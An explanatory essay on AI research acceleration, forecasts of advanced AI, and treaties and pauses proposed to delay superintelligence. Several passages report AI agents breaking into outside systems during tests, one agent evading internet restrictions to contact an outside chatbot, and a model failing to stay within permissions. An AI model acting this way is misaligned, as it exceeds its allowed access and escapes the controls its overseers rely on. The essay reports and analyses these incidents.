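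A point on the index has no natural meaning, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates from Epoch which imply that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 15 points. Epoch puts recent growth at 14 points a year, so the best models gain nearly as much each year as they would from a tenfold increase in computing power. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen slightly faster, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.

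This progress is fast but fairly steady. However, Epoch mostly sees models that companies have released, and the models companies keep for their own use may be further ahead.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI does more of the research that produces better AI, progress may accelerate, and advanced AI may arrive sooner than today's trends imply. Most evidence on this comes from AI companies, which have a stake in the answer. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based these figures on ratings by its own models.

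OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) complete research tasks without help. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warns that the figures don't follow a fixed set of tasks, since researchers may have given agents different work as the agents improved. Its staff also say that people came up with most of the main ideas behind its latest models.

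Companies' surveys of their own staff are weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report from February, criticised the small sample and framing of a staff survey, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its case.

From August to October 2026, METR researchers worked at Anthropic with access to internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published in November, concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts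 for about 80% of it, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publishing it could help other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees with many of the conclusions but notes that METR found AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

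The result also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. Anthropic's progress in earlier years may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals' are.

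Anthropic's own figures were lower until recently. In August it told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the best estimate just below two times. The system card (a technical report on a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, still short of a sustained doubling, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The November estimate is higher partly because it includes unreleased models.

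### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

Better AI helps researchers find better training methods, which produce better AI. This loop is slowed because the easy discoveries come first and each further one takes more effort. Cunningham and colleagues find in their model that the loop would keep accelerating progress, even if companies added no more researchers or computing power, if each extra point on the Epoch index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since the first coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

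A loop below the threshold can still speed up research a great deal. Suppose, as a simplification, that each gain leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large (9% divided by 15%). One unit of progress made by people then leads to 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5 units in total. If the 9% rose to 12%, the total would be 5, and at 15% it would have no limit. So METR's finding of a doubling is compatible with a loop that can't yet sustain itself, and a modestly stronger loop could matter more than the doubling has.

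Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, but in a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration of their estimate "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The acceleration might also fade if researchers ran short of data or of computing power for experiments. In its work at Anthropic, METR saw no sign that a serious bottleneck would arise in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times and isn't confident.

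*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows mathematically that a system can begin to amplify its own improvements before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be rapid without any such amplification. The pace of progress alone therefore won't show when amplification has begun, and a government waiting for a visible surge might notice too late.

### What forecasters expect

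The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, has some of the shortest timelines. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave the end of 2028 as his median forecast for when AI will fully automate AI research. He expects this to lead to superintelligence, but the forecast does not cover when society will have changed. He argues that people have repeatedly named barriers to progress and that AI has overcome them within a couple of years. In his view, the strongest remaining candidate is that AI needs far more data than people do to learn something, but AI research can generate large amounts of data for itself.

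OpenAI aims to have an AI system that can do deep-learning research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It may well miss that target.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has separate questions for an easier and a harder definition of general AI. In July 2026, the combined forecast was August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI, which must pass a short list of tests, and October 2032 for the first "general" AI. The requirements for the 2032 forecast include passing a long conversation test against expert judges and directing a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

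The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and "superforecasters", who have an unusually good forecasting record, when an AI system will be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. After including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen, the experts' chance of such a system by 2050 is only about 40%, so their overall median is later. But the institute has also found that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating AI progress on tests.

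Some sceptics think current methods will never produce human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, who helped to develop the neural networks on which today's AI depends, calls large language models (the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude) "not a viable path" to it, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. If he is right, test scores could keep rising for years while AGI still required a discovery whose timing nobody can predict. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, notes that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the 20th century, and that AI companies benefit from a date close enough to attract investment. That record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it is weaker evidence about models that can already do a week's programming.

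AI could also become very capable before it changes society much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow abilities, such as making AI training more efficient, and the broad abilities that most work requires. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Forecasts should therefore put automated research earlier than transformative AI, perhaps by years. These forecasts also depend on what people choose to do. In 2026, for example, companies paused some of their training.

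The evidence is consistent with several dates. Arrival in about 2030 fits the AI Futures forecast if there is a short delay, 2035 is slightly later than the Metaculus date for general AI, and 2050 is close to the expert panel's median. Recent evidence of acceleration makes 2030 harder to dismiss than it was a year ago, but it comes mainly from checkable tasks at one company, so it doesn't make 2050 implausible.

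### Reform times against arrival dates

Governments that start at the beginning of 2027 would have about four years until the end of 2030, nine until the end of 2035, and 24 until the end of 2050. The entries below compare those periods with reform times from earlier cases and projections. Most are optimistic because they assume that governments start at once and do as well as the precedent.

| Reform, with its precedent | Time needed | About 2030 | About 2035 | About 2050 |
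|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments (United States, 2020) | Weeks | Finished | Finished | Finished |
| Shared control of a key industry (French–German coal and steel) | Just over 2 years | Finished | Finished | Finished |
| General privacy law (China, European Union) | 1 to 6 years | Finished only at China's speed | Finished | Finished |
| Arms treaty with tested inspection methods (New START) | 9 years | Inspections begun | Nearly finished | Finished |
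| Lasting reconciliation (France and Germany) | About 13 years | Started | Started | Finished |
| International tax (global minimum tax) | Over 13 years | Under negotiation | Agreed | Probably finished |
| Arms treaty from scratch (START) | 19 years | Under negotiation | Nearly agreed | Finished |
| Pensions that fit an older population | Until the 2040s | Law passed | Being phased in | Finished |
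| Ozone recovery outside the Antarctic | Until 2045 | Started | Started | Finished |
| An end to further warming | Until about 2050 | Started | Started | Just finished |
| Majority worker ownership (Sweden's original plan) | 35 years | Started | Started | Unfinished |
| An end to world population growth | Until the 2060s | Unfinished | Unfinished | Unfinished |
| Ozone recovery over the Antarctic | Until 2066 | Started | Started | Unfinished |
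| Warming back to 1.5°C | Until about 2100 | Unfinished | Unfinished | Unfinished |

If advanced AI arrives in about 2030, governments can finish only reforms that need little new administration or few partners, such as cash payments, a quick privacy law, or a small agreement between countries that badly want one. They could start pension reform, a new arms treaty or an international tax, but not finish them. With another five years, they could finish a privacy law at Europe's pace and most of the work on a treaty like New START. By 2050, they would have time for nearly everything that depends on laws and agreements.

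Three of the reforms in the table can't be finished by any of these dates because they depend on changes in populations or the atmosphere. Gradual worker ownership would be complete about 12 years after 2050. Higher birth rates would only be starting to relieve population ageing by 2050, and extreme poverty has no projected end date on present trends.

Most of the reforms that can't be finished in time aren't needed for advanced AI to arrive safely. The most urgent requirement is that the leading AI states can agree on limits and check them, and how long that would take is very uncertain. An AI treaty would probably take longer than New START but less time than START, since negotiators have decades of experience with arms control but no tested way to count and inspect AI as they do warheads. That gives a range of nine to 19 years, although inspections could begin within about two years of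 the first talks if the process went as fast as New START. If advanced AI arrives in 2030, whether inspections begin before then could depend on whether governments start talks in 2027 or 2029.

Checks that stop a small group from taking lasting power are harder to match to a past case, because recent privacy laws mostly restrict companies. No case in the table is a good precedent for creating such checks in a country that lacks them.

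### Planning for an uncertain date

A reform that would be finished before the average forecast date for advanced AI can still be a worse choice than a quicker reform that does less good. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2035 or 2050, which makes the average date about 2038. A slow reform would be ready in 2037 and do 20 units of good if it were in place when AI arrived. A quick one would be ready in 2029 and do 10. The slow reform would be in time only if AI arrived in 2050, so its expected value is 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7. The quick reform would be in time in all three cases, so its expected value is 10. If a planner knew that AI would arrive in 2050, the slow reform would be twice as good.

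The same arithmetic is a reason to put the useful part of a slow reform first. New START's inspections began years before its final limits took effect. Had they waited for those limits, they would have done little for anyone who feared an early crisis. Governments can likewise set up contacts between officials and agree on how to report accidents before they settle the hardest limits on AI.

There are two exceptions. First, some slow reforms are worth starting now because a late start would lose the benefit even if AI took until 2050. A pension reform that begins in 2040, for example, will not be ready by then. Second, if AI arriving in 2030 would lead to disaster whatever governments did beforehand, a reform gains nothing from being ready in 2029, and planners should concentrate on later dates. Few people who study the subject claim to know that an early arrival is hopeless, so the extra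 chance of being in time should usually count in a quick reform's favour, provided the reform lasts until AI arrives. A payment or an agreement that lapses in 2029 would not help in 2030.

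## Can advanced AI be delayed?

A delay of even a few years would let governments finish several more reforms before advanced AI arrived. But the companies and governments that would have to slow down all have reasons to keep going.

### Why rivals race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the problem as a game between two countries that each choose whether to race for AGI. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing have in mind and revise them in three steps. The scores below are for one country, and its rival faces the same choice. Only the order of the scores is meant to matter, not their size.

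| Version of the game | Neither races | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the argument for racing, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the country scores 4 by racing instead of 3 by holding back, and if the rival races, the country scores 2 instead of 0. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and score 2, although both would have scored 3 if they had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

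Counting the dangers of a race lowers the score when both sides race, but it changes neither side's choice, because racing still scores 1 and letting the rival win scores 0. Convincing two governments that a race is dangerous may therefore not stop them. They would have to believe that racing each other is worse than letting the rival win, a possibility that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention but set aside.

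They then question whether winning the race would let a country dominate others. A country may need to be many steps ahead to do that, and long leads are hard to keep when rivals can copy a model, steal it or sabotage the project. Without dominance, racing alone is no better for a country than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it still has a slight advantage. A country that races is no worse off if its rival holds back and better off if its rival races, so a nervous government would probably still race.

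Restraint becomes the better choice only when cooperation itself brings gains, such as shared safety research and a lower risk of war. The game is then a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but are each tempted to go after a hare. Both countries would prefer that neither race, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to.

With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If being left behind scores −10 instead of 0, that threshold rises to about 85%. The scores are only illustrative, but they show how two governments that both prefer restraint can end up racing.

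Verification helps because a country that can monitor its rival's data centres would notice cheating before falling far behind. Enforcement makes it less attractive for one country to race while others hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but admit that few concrete proposals exist for penalties strong enough to change a major power's behaviour. They also warn that racing can be self-fulfilling, since a country that sees its rival racing will conclude that it must race too.

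Sabotage is a harsher way to change the payoffs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another by threatening to disable any project that comes close to superintelligence, with cyberattacks if possible and missiles as a last resort. This needs no treaty, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it could do more than slow AI for a while. Better methods and chips would eventually make giant data centres unnecessary, leaving fewer obvious targets. If companies also learned to keep out hackers, states could carry out their threats only with missiles.

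### Who has to stop

A company or country that stops alone gains no more time than its lead over its competitors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, somebody would probably catch up in a couple of years.

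This assumes that the followers would keep up their speed with nobody to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks they wouldn't. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, he argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China as well. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. If he is right, one country could gain more time than its lead suggests, though a rival with good researchers and enough chips would presumably keep going at a slower pace.

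### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and their paper includes a full draft treaty. They think AI developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, but they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Governments already take strict precautions, for example in the nuclear industry, against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Scher and colleagues republished the proposal in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI.

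The treaty works mainly through chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover new models much smaller than today's best. People could keep using the models they already have.

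Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a secret project using them would pass 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach the banned 10²⁴. The draft treats chips that work together over a network as one group, to stop people from splitting a large project among many small sites.

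Governments would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence work and surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because each of the two powers would assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running finished models or training new ones. They would need constant physical access until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

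Controlling chips isn't enough, because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without needing permission. The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, so inspectors could interview many of them and rely on whistleblowers.

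The research ban is probably the weakest part of the treaty, because a new training method may fit on a few pages and is harder to detect than a large data centre, which can use as much electricity as a city. A ban could still slow research by keeping it out of universities and journals and denying researchers the chips to test their ideas at scale.

The United States and China would govern the treaty through a council in which each has a veto. Members would withhold AI chips from countries that refused to join, and they could go beyond sanctions to disrupt a dangerous project. Scher's talk lists destroying infrastructure as one option, so the treaty could itself lead to an armed attack.

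The halt might last for decades, until researchers had years of success in solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods worked. Scher and colleagues add that leaders might also want progress on unemployment, concentrated power and international stability, which would make society's readiness a formal condition for building superintelligence. Because the council acts only by consensus, either power could then prolong the halt by insisting that the world was not ready.

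Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. They suggest working towards the treaty in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building. But the treaty would get harder to enforce over time, because it controls how people train AI much more than how they use it. Once a model can do much of AI research by itself, inspectors would also have to police how people use it. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI, suggests that models may soon reach this point.

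### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends slowing AI down instead of stopping it. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the authors don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries follow their own interests.

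Like the MIRI treaty, Plan A starts with chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and a few factories make them. The two governments send inspectors to the factories, use customer records to trace chips already sold, and move those chips to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready. The initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

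If inspectors missed 1.5% of the AI chips in a country with five million, 75,000 would stay hidden. The MIRI treaty is meant to leave nobody with more than 16 outside monitoring. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 75,000 chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But no government has ever tried to find every AI chip. If inspectors missed 10%, the secret project would have nearly seven times as much computing power and would presumably become dangerous much sooner.

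After an initial pause, companies may train better models up to a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts. Researchers then use those systems to work on alignment before anyone builds more capable ones.

Plan A would have companies publish their research, the opposite of MIRI's ban. A company that can't keep a discovery secret has less reason to race for it, and outsiders can see whether its work is safe. The finished models would stay private, however. *A short summary of ai 2040 plan a* assumes that getting from expert-level AI to superintelligence takes only two months at full speed, so a secret project that obtained an expert-level model could reach superintelligence quickly. The published research would help a secret project too.

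Alexander gives several reasons why the deal can't last forever. Governments abandon treaties, as they did with START's successor and the Iran deal. If a deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 21% chance of lasting 30. Any secret project also gets closer to success each year. Eventually, chips and training methods may improve so much that a university could train a dangerous model on its own computers, and inspectors can't watch every university. During a delay, the world also remains exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might reduce. He concludes that a delay should last decades at most.

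If the deal collapsed, both countries would have far more computing power than when it began. In the scenario, China therefore builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. Each country would destroy its own chips rather than let the other take them, so neither could use them to race. The plan is clever, but it is hard to imagine either government agreeing to it.

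In July the authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, though Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate. He thinks there is about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan. Combined with the July range, that gives a 4–17% chance that governments adopt it and avoid catastrophe. Kokotajlo recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

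The odds are low partly because the United States and China may never agree on terms. Alexander thinks China would accept a deal because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would reject the deal for the same reason, since it would give China American methods and time to catch up. If the terms instead kept America well ahead, China would see them as a way to hold it back. Verification could ease each side's doubts about whether the other would keep the deal, but it can't settle their disagreement about the terms.

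Kokotajlo's best reply is that the leading country is in danger from its own AI. He thinks AI could turn on its makers or help an American president seize power, so Americans have reasons to want a deal even while they are winning. Nuclear weapons are different because they are very unlikely to go off by accident, and a president can't easily use them to become a dictator. This argument may persuade people who share his view of the danger, but a government that trusts its companies to control their AI would have little reason to give up its lead.

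The scenario also considers Plan S, a complete halt to making AI more capable. It argues that governments should prefer Plan S if they expect a deal to be stable and see little safety benefit in building somewhat better AI while it lasts. It favors Plan A, however, arguing that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and the race would then resume. The versions of Plan S it rates highest are also temporary, with several years to think and plan before development resumes.

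### What earlier restraint suggests

People have held back promising technologies before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease or cancer. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules, such as using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. The American government issued its own guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, when the feared accidents hadn't happened.

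The pause on recombinant DNA experiments was easy to keep. It lasted seven months, covered only some experiments, and bound a small group of scientists who mostly depended on public grants. Hardly any companies were involved yet. AI also has a small group of leading researchers, but they work for companies that compete for enormous revenues. The DNA pause worked partly because scientists used it to write rules that would let them start again. An AI pause could be used the same way, but nobody yet has a safeguard for superintelligence equivalent to the weakened bacteria that made the DNA experiments safer.

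The restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first sheep cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Within two weeks, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and many countries later banned cloning to produce babies. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so the technical barrier has probably shrunk, but nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. The restraint has held without a binding worldwide treaty, or even a federal ban in the United States.

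However, few people want a cloned baby. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, most of the public finds the idea repellent, and a country that clones people gains no advantage over its rivals. Restraint is also easier to sustain when one violation does limited harm. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, despite wide agreement among scientists that nobody should do so yet. China imprisoned him, and the norm survived. But a single company or country that broke a ban on superintelligence might do irreversible harm.

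Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because governments thought they might be useful in war. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspections. So a norm may be enough when nobody has much to gain by breaking it, but a ban on something as valuable as advanced AI would need inspectors.

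### Letters and company pauses

The best-known appeal for a pause is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre helped to found. Signed by more than 30,000 people, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Signers ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, but governments didn't impose a ban.

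Companies were also becoming less willing to promise a pause. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. The publication Transformer reported in "The end of voluntary pauses" that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Given the payoffs, a company that expects others to overtake it has less reason to stop.

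Two AI companies have paused some of their training after security incidents. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI reported in "Path to Astra" that it paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

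Competitors did not wait. DeepSeek released a test model on 21 August, as Bloomberg reported, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold. The pauses also did not delay either company's new models for long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 a day after its announcement, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI went further later that month, after one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause other work on its most capable models, including training. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions in tests. Two days after that news, Google announced its next leading model, Gemini 4 Argon.

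A company will evidently stop some of its work when its systems misbehave, even at a real cost. But each of these pauses responded to a fault the company hoped to fix. None was meant to give society more time, and none required competitors to do anything.

Companies that agree among themselves to pause may break competition law by holding back products, so they might need governments to permit or require a pause. Pressure for some kind of coordination was nonetheless growing inside the industry, with a letter from employees in July and Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally.

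Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies should pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Outside evaluators can tell the public how fast a company is moving but don't slow it down.

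### Governments start to talk

President Trump has refused to slow AI. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement for companies to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, courts can't enforce it, and none of those measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

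The United States and China had begun talking a few days earlier. Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's September meeting with Xi Jinping (Atlantic Council, *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*, 2026). The two leaders agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

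In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the talks to lead the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the two countries would keep competing and should have no illusions about their differences.

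Trump and Xi met again later that month, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. The agreement Bessent described may be broader than Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and which both governments put in writing.

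At the Shenzhen summit Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said that it needed watching, but he rejected any global rules that would "control or stifle" it. Some American politicians do want AI controlled. On 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari then called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this couldn't wait until 2027.

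These talks resemble the first stage of the MIRI plan, which starts with openness and confidence-building. An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, and shared testing methods could help officials agree on what counts as dangerous. Neither would let one country see what the other is training. Before either country could benefit from restraint, the two governments would have to negotiate limits and inspections, and Trump has so far ruled out the limits.

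## How long a delay would be worth its cost?

If the United States and China agreed to delay advanced AI, they would still have to decide how long to wait. A delay would give researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to carry out reforms. But about 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might have saved some of those who die during the delay.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, looks for the best date to launch superintelligence from a person-affecting view, which counts benefits and harms to people alive today and gives no weight to people who might be born later. Responding to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that everyone alive today will also die if nobody builds it, most of them within a few decades. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for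 a fatal illness, where the patient may die during the operation but is also in danger without it.

### Now or never

The first version of Bostrom's model has only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would end ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

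If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true whenever x is below 97%.

The general formula also allows for the quality of life. Bostrom writes m₀ for a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m₁ for the chance afterwards, with q₀ and q₁ for how good life is before and after. An immediate launch is better than none if

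x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and equal quality of life, the threshold is 97.1%. If life afterwards is twice as good, it rises to 98.6%. But if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, because ageing is harder to stop, the threshold falls to 33%. The 97.1% figure therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption about ageing.

The 97% is also only the risk at which launching stops being better than never having superintelligence. Nobody should launch at a 90% risk if waiting ten years would lower it to 30%.

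### When waiting makes AI safer

The next version lets people choose a date. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed proportion g each year as safety research advances, while people keep dying at the rate m₀. The best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g)

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. For example, suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls each year by 5% of its remaining level. The formula gives a wait of 8.8 years, by which time the risk is 32%. With that wait, average remaining life is about 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

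The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cover many other combinations, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

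When safety research is very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work. When it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to make up for the deaths. The long waits come in between, or when the starting risk is extreme. (For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the published table repeats the figure of 14.3 years. This looks like a slip, since the paper's own formula gives about 31.)

Bostrom then adds three complications. First, some people care less about the distant future, so he discounts later years by 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years at full value and 40 years are worth about 18, so the gain from superintelligence falls from 35-fold to less than twofold. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. Second, he assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good. Third, he lets additional years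 lose value as life gets longer, because few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

These are the best waits when the risk starts at 50%, with each row keeping the assumptions above it:

| Assumption added | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
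| Later years count 3% less each year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
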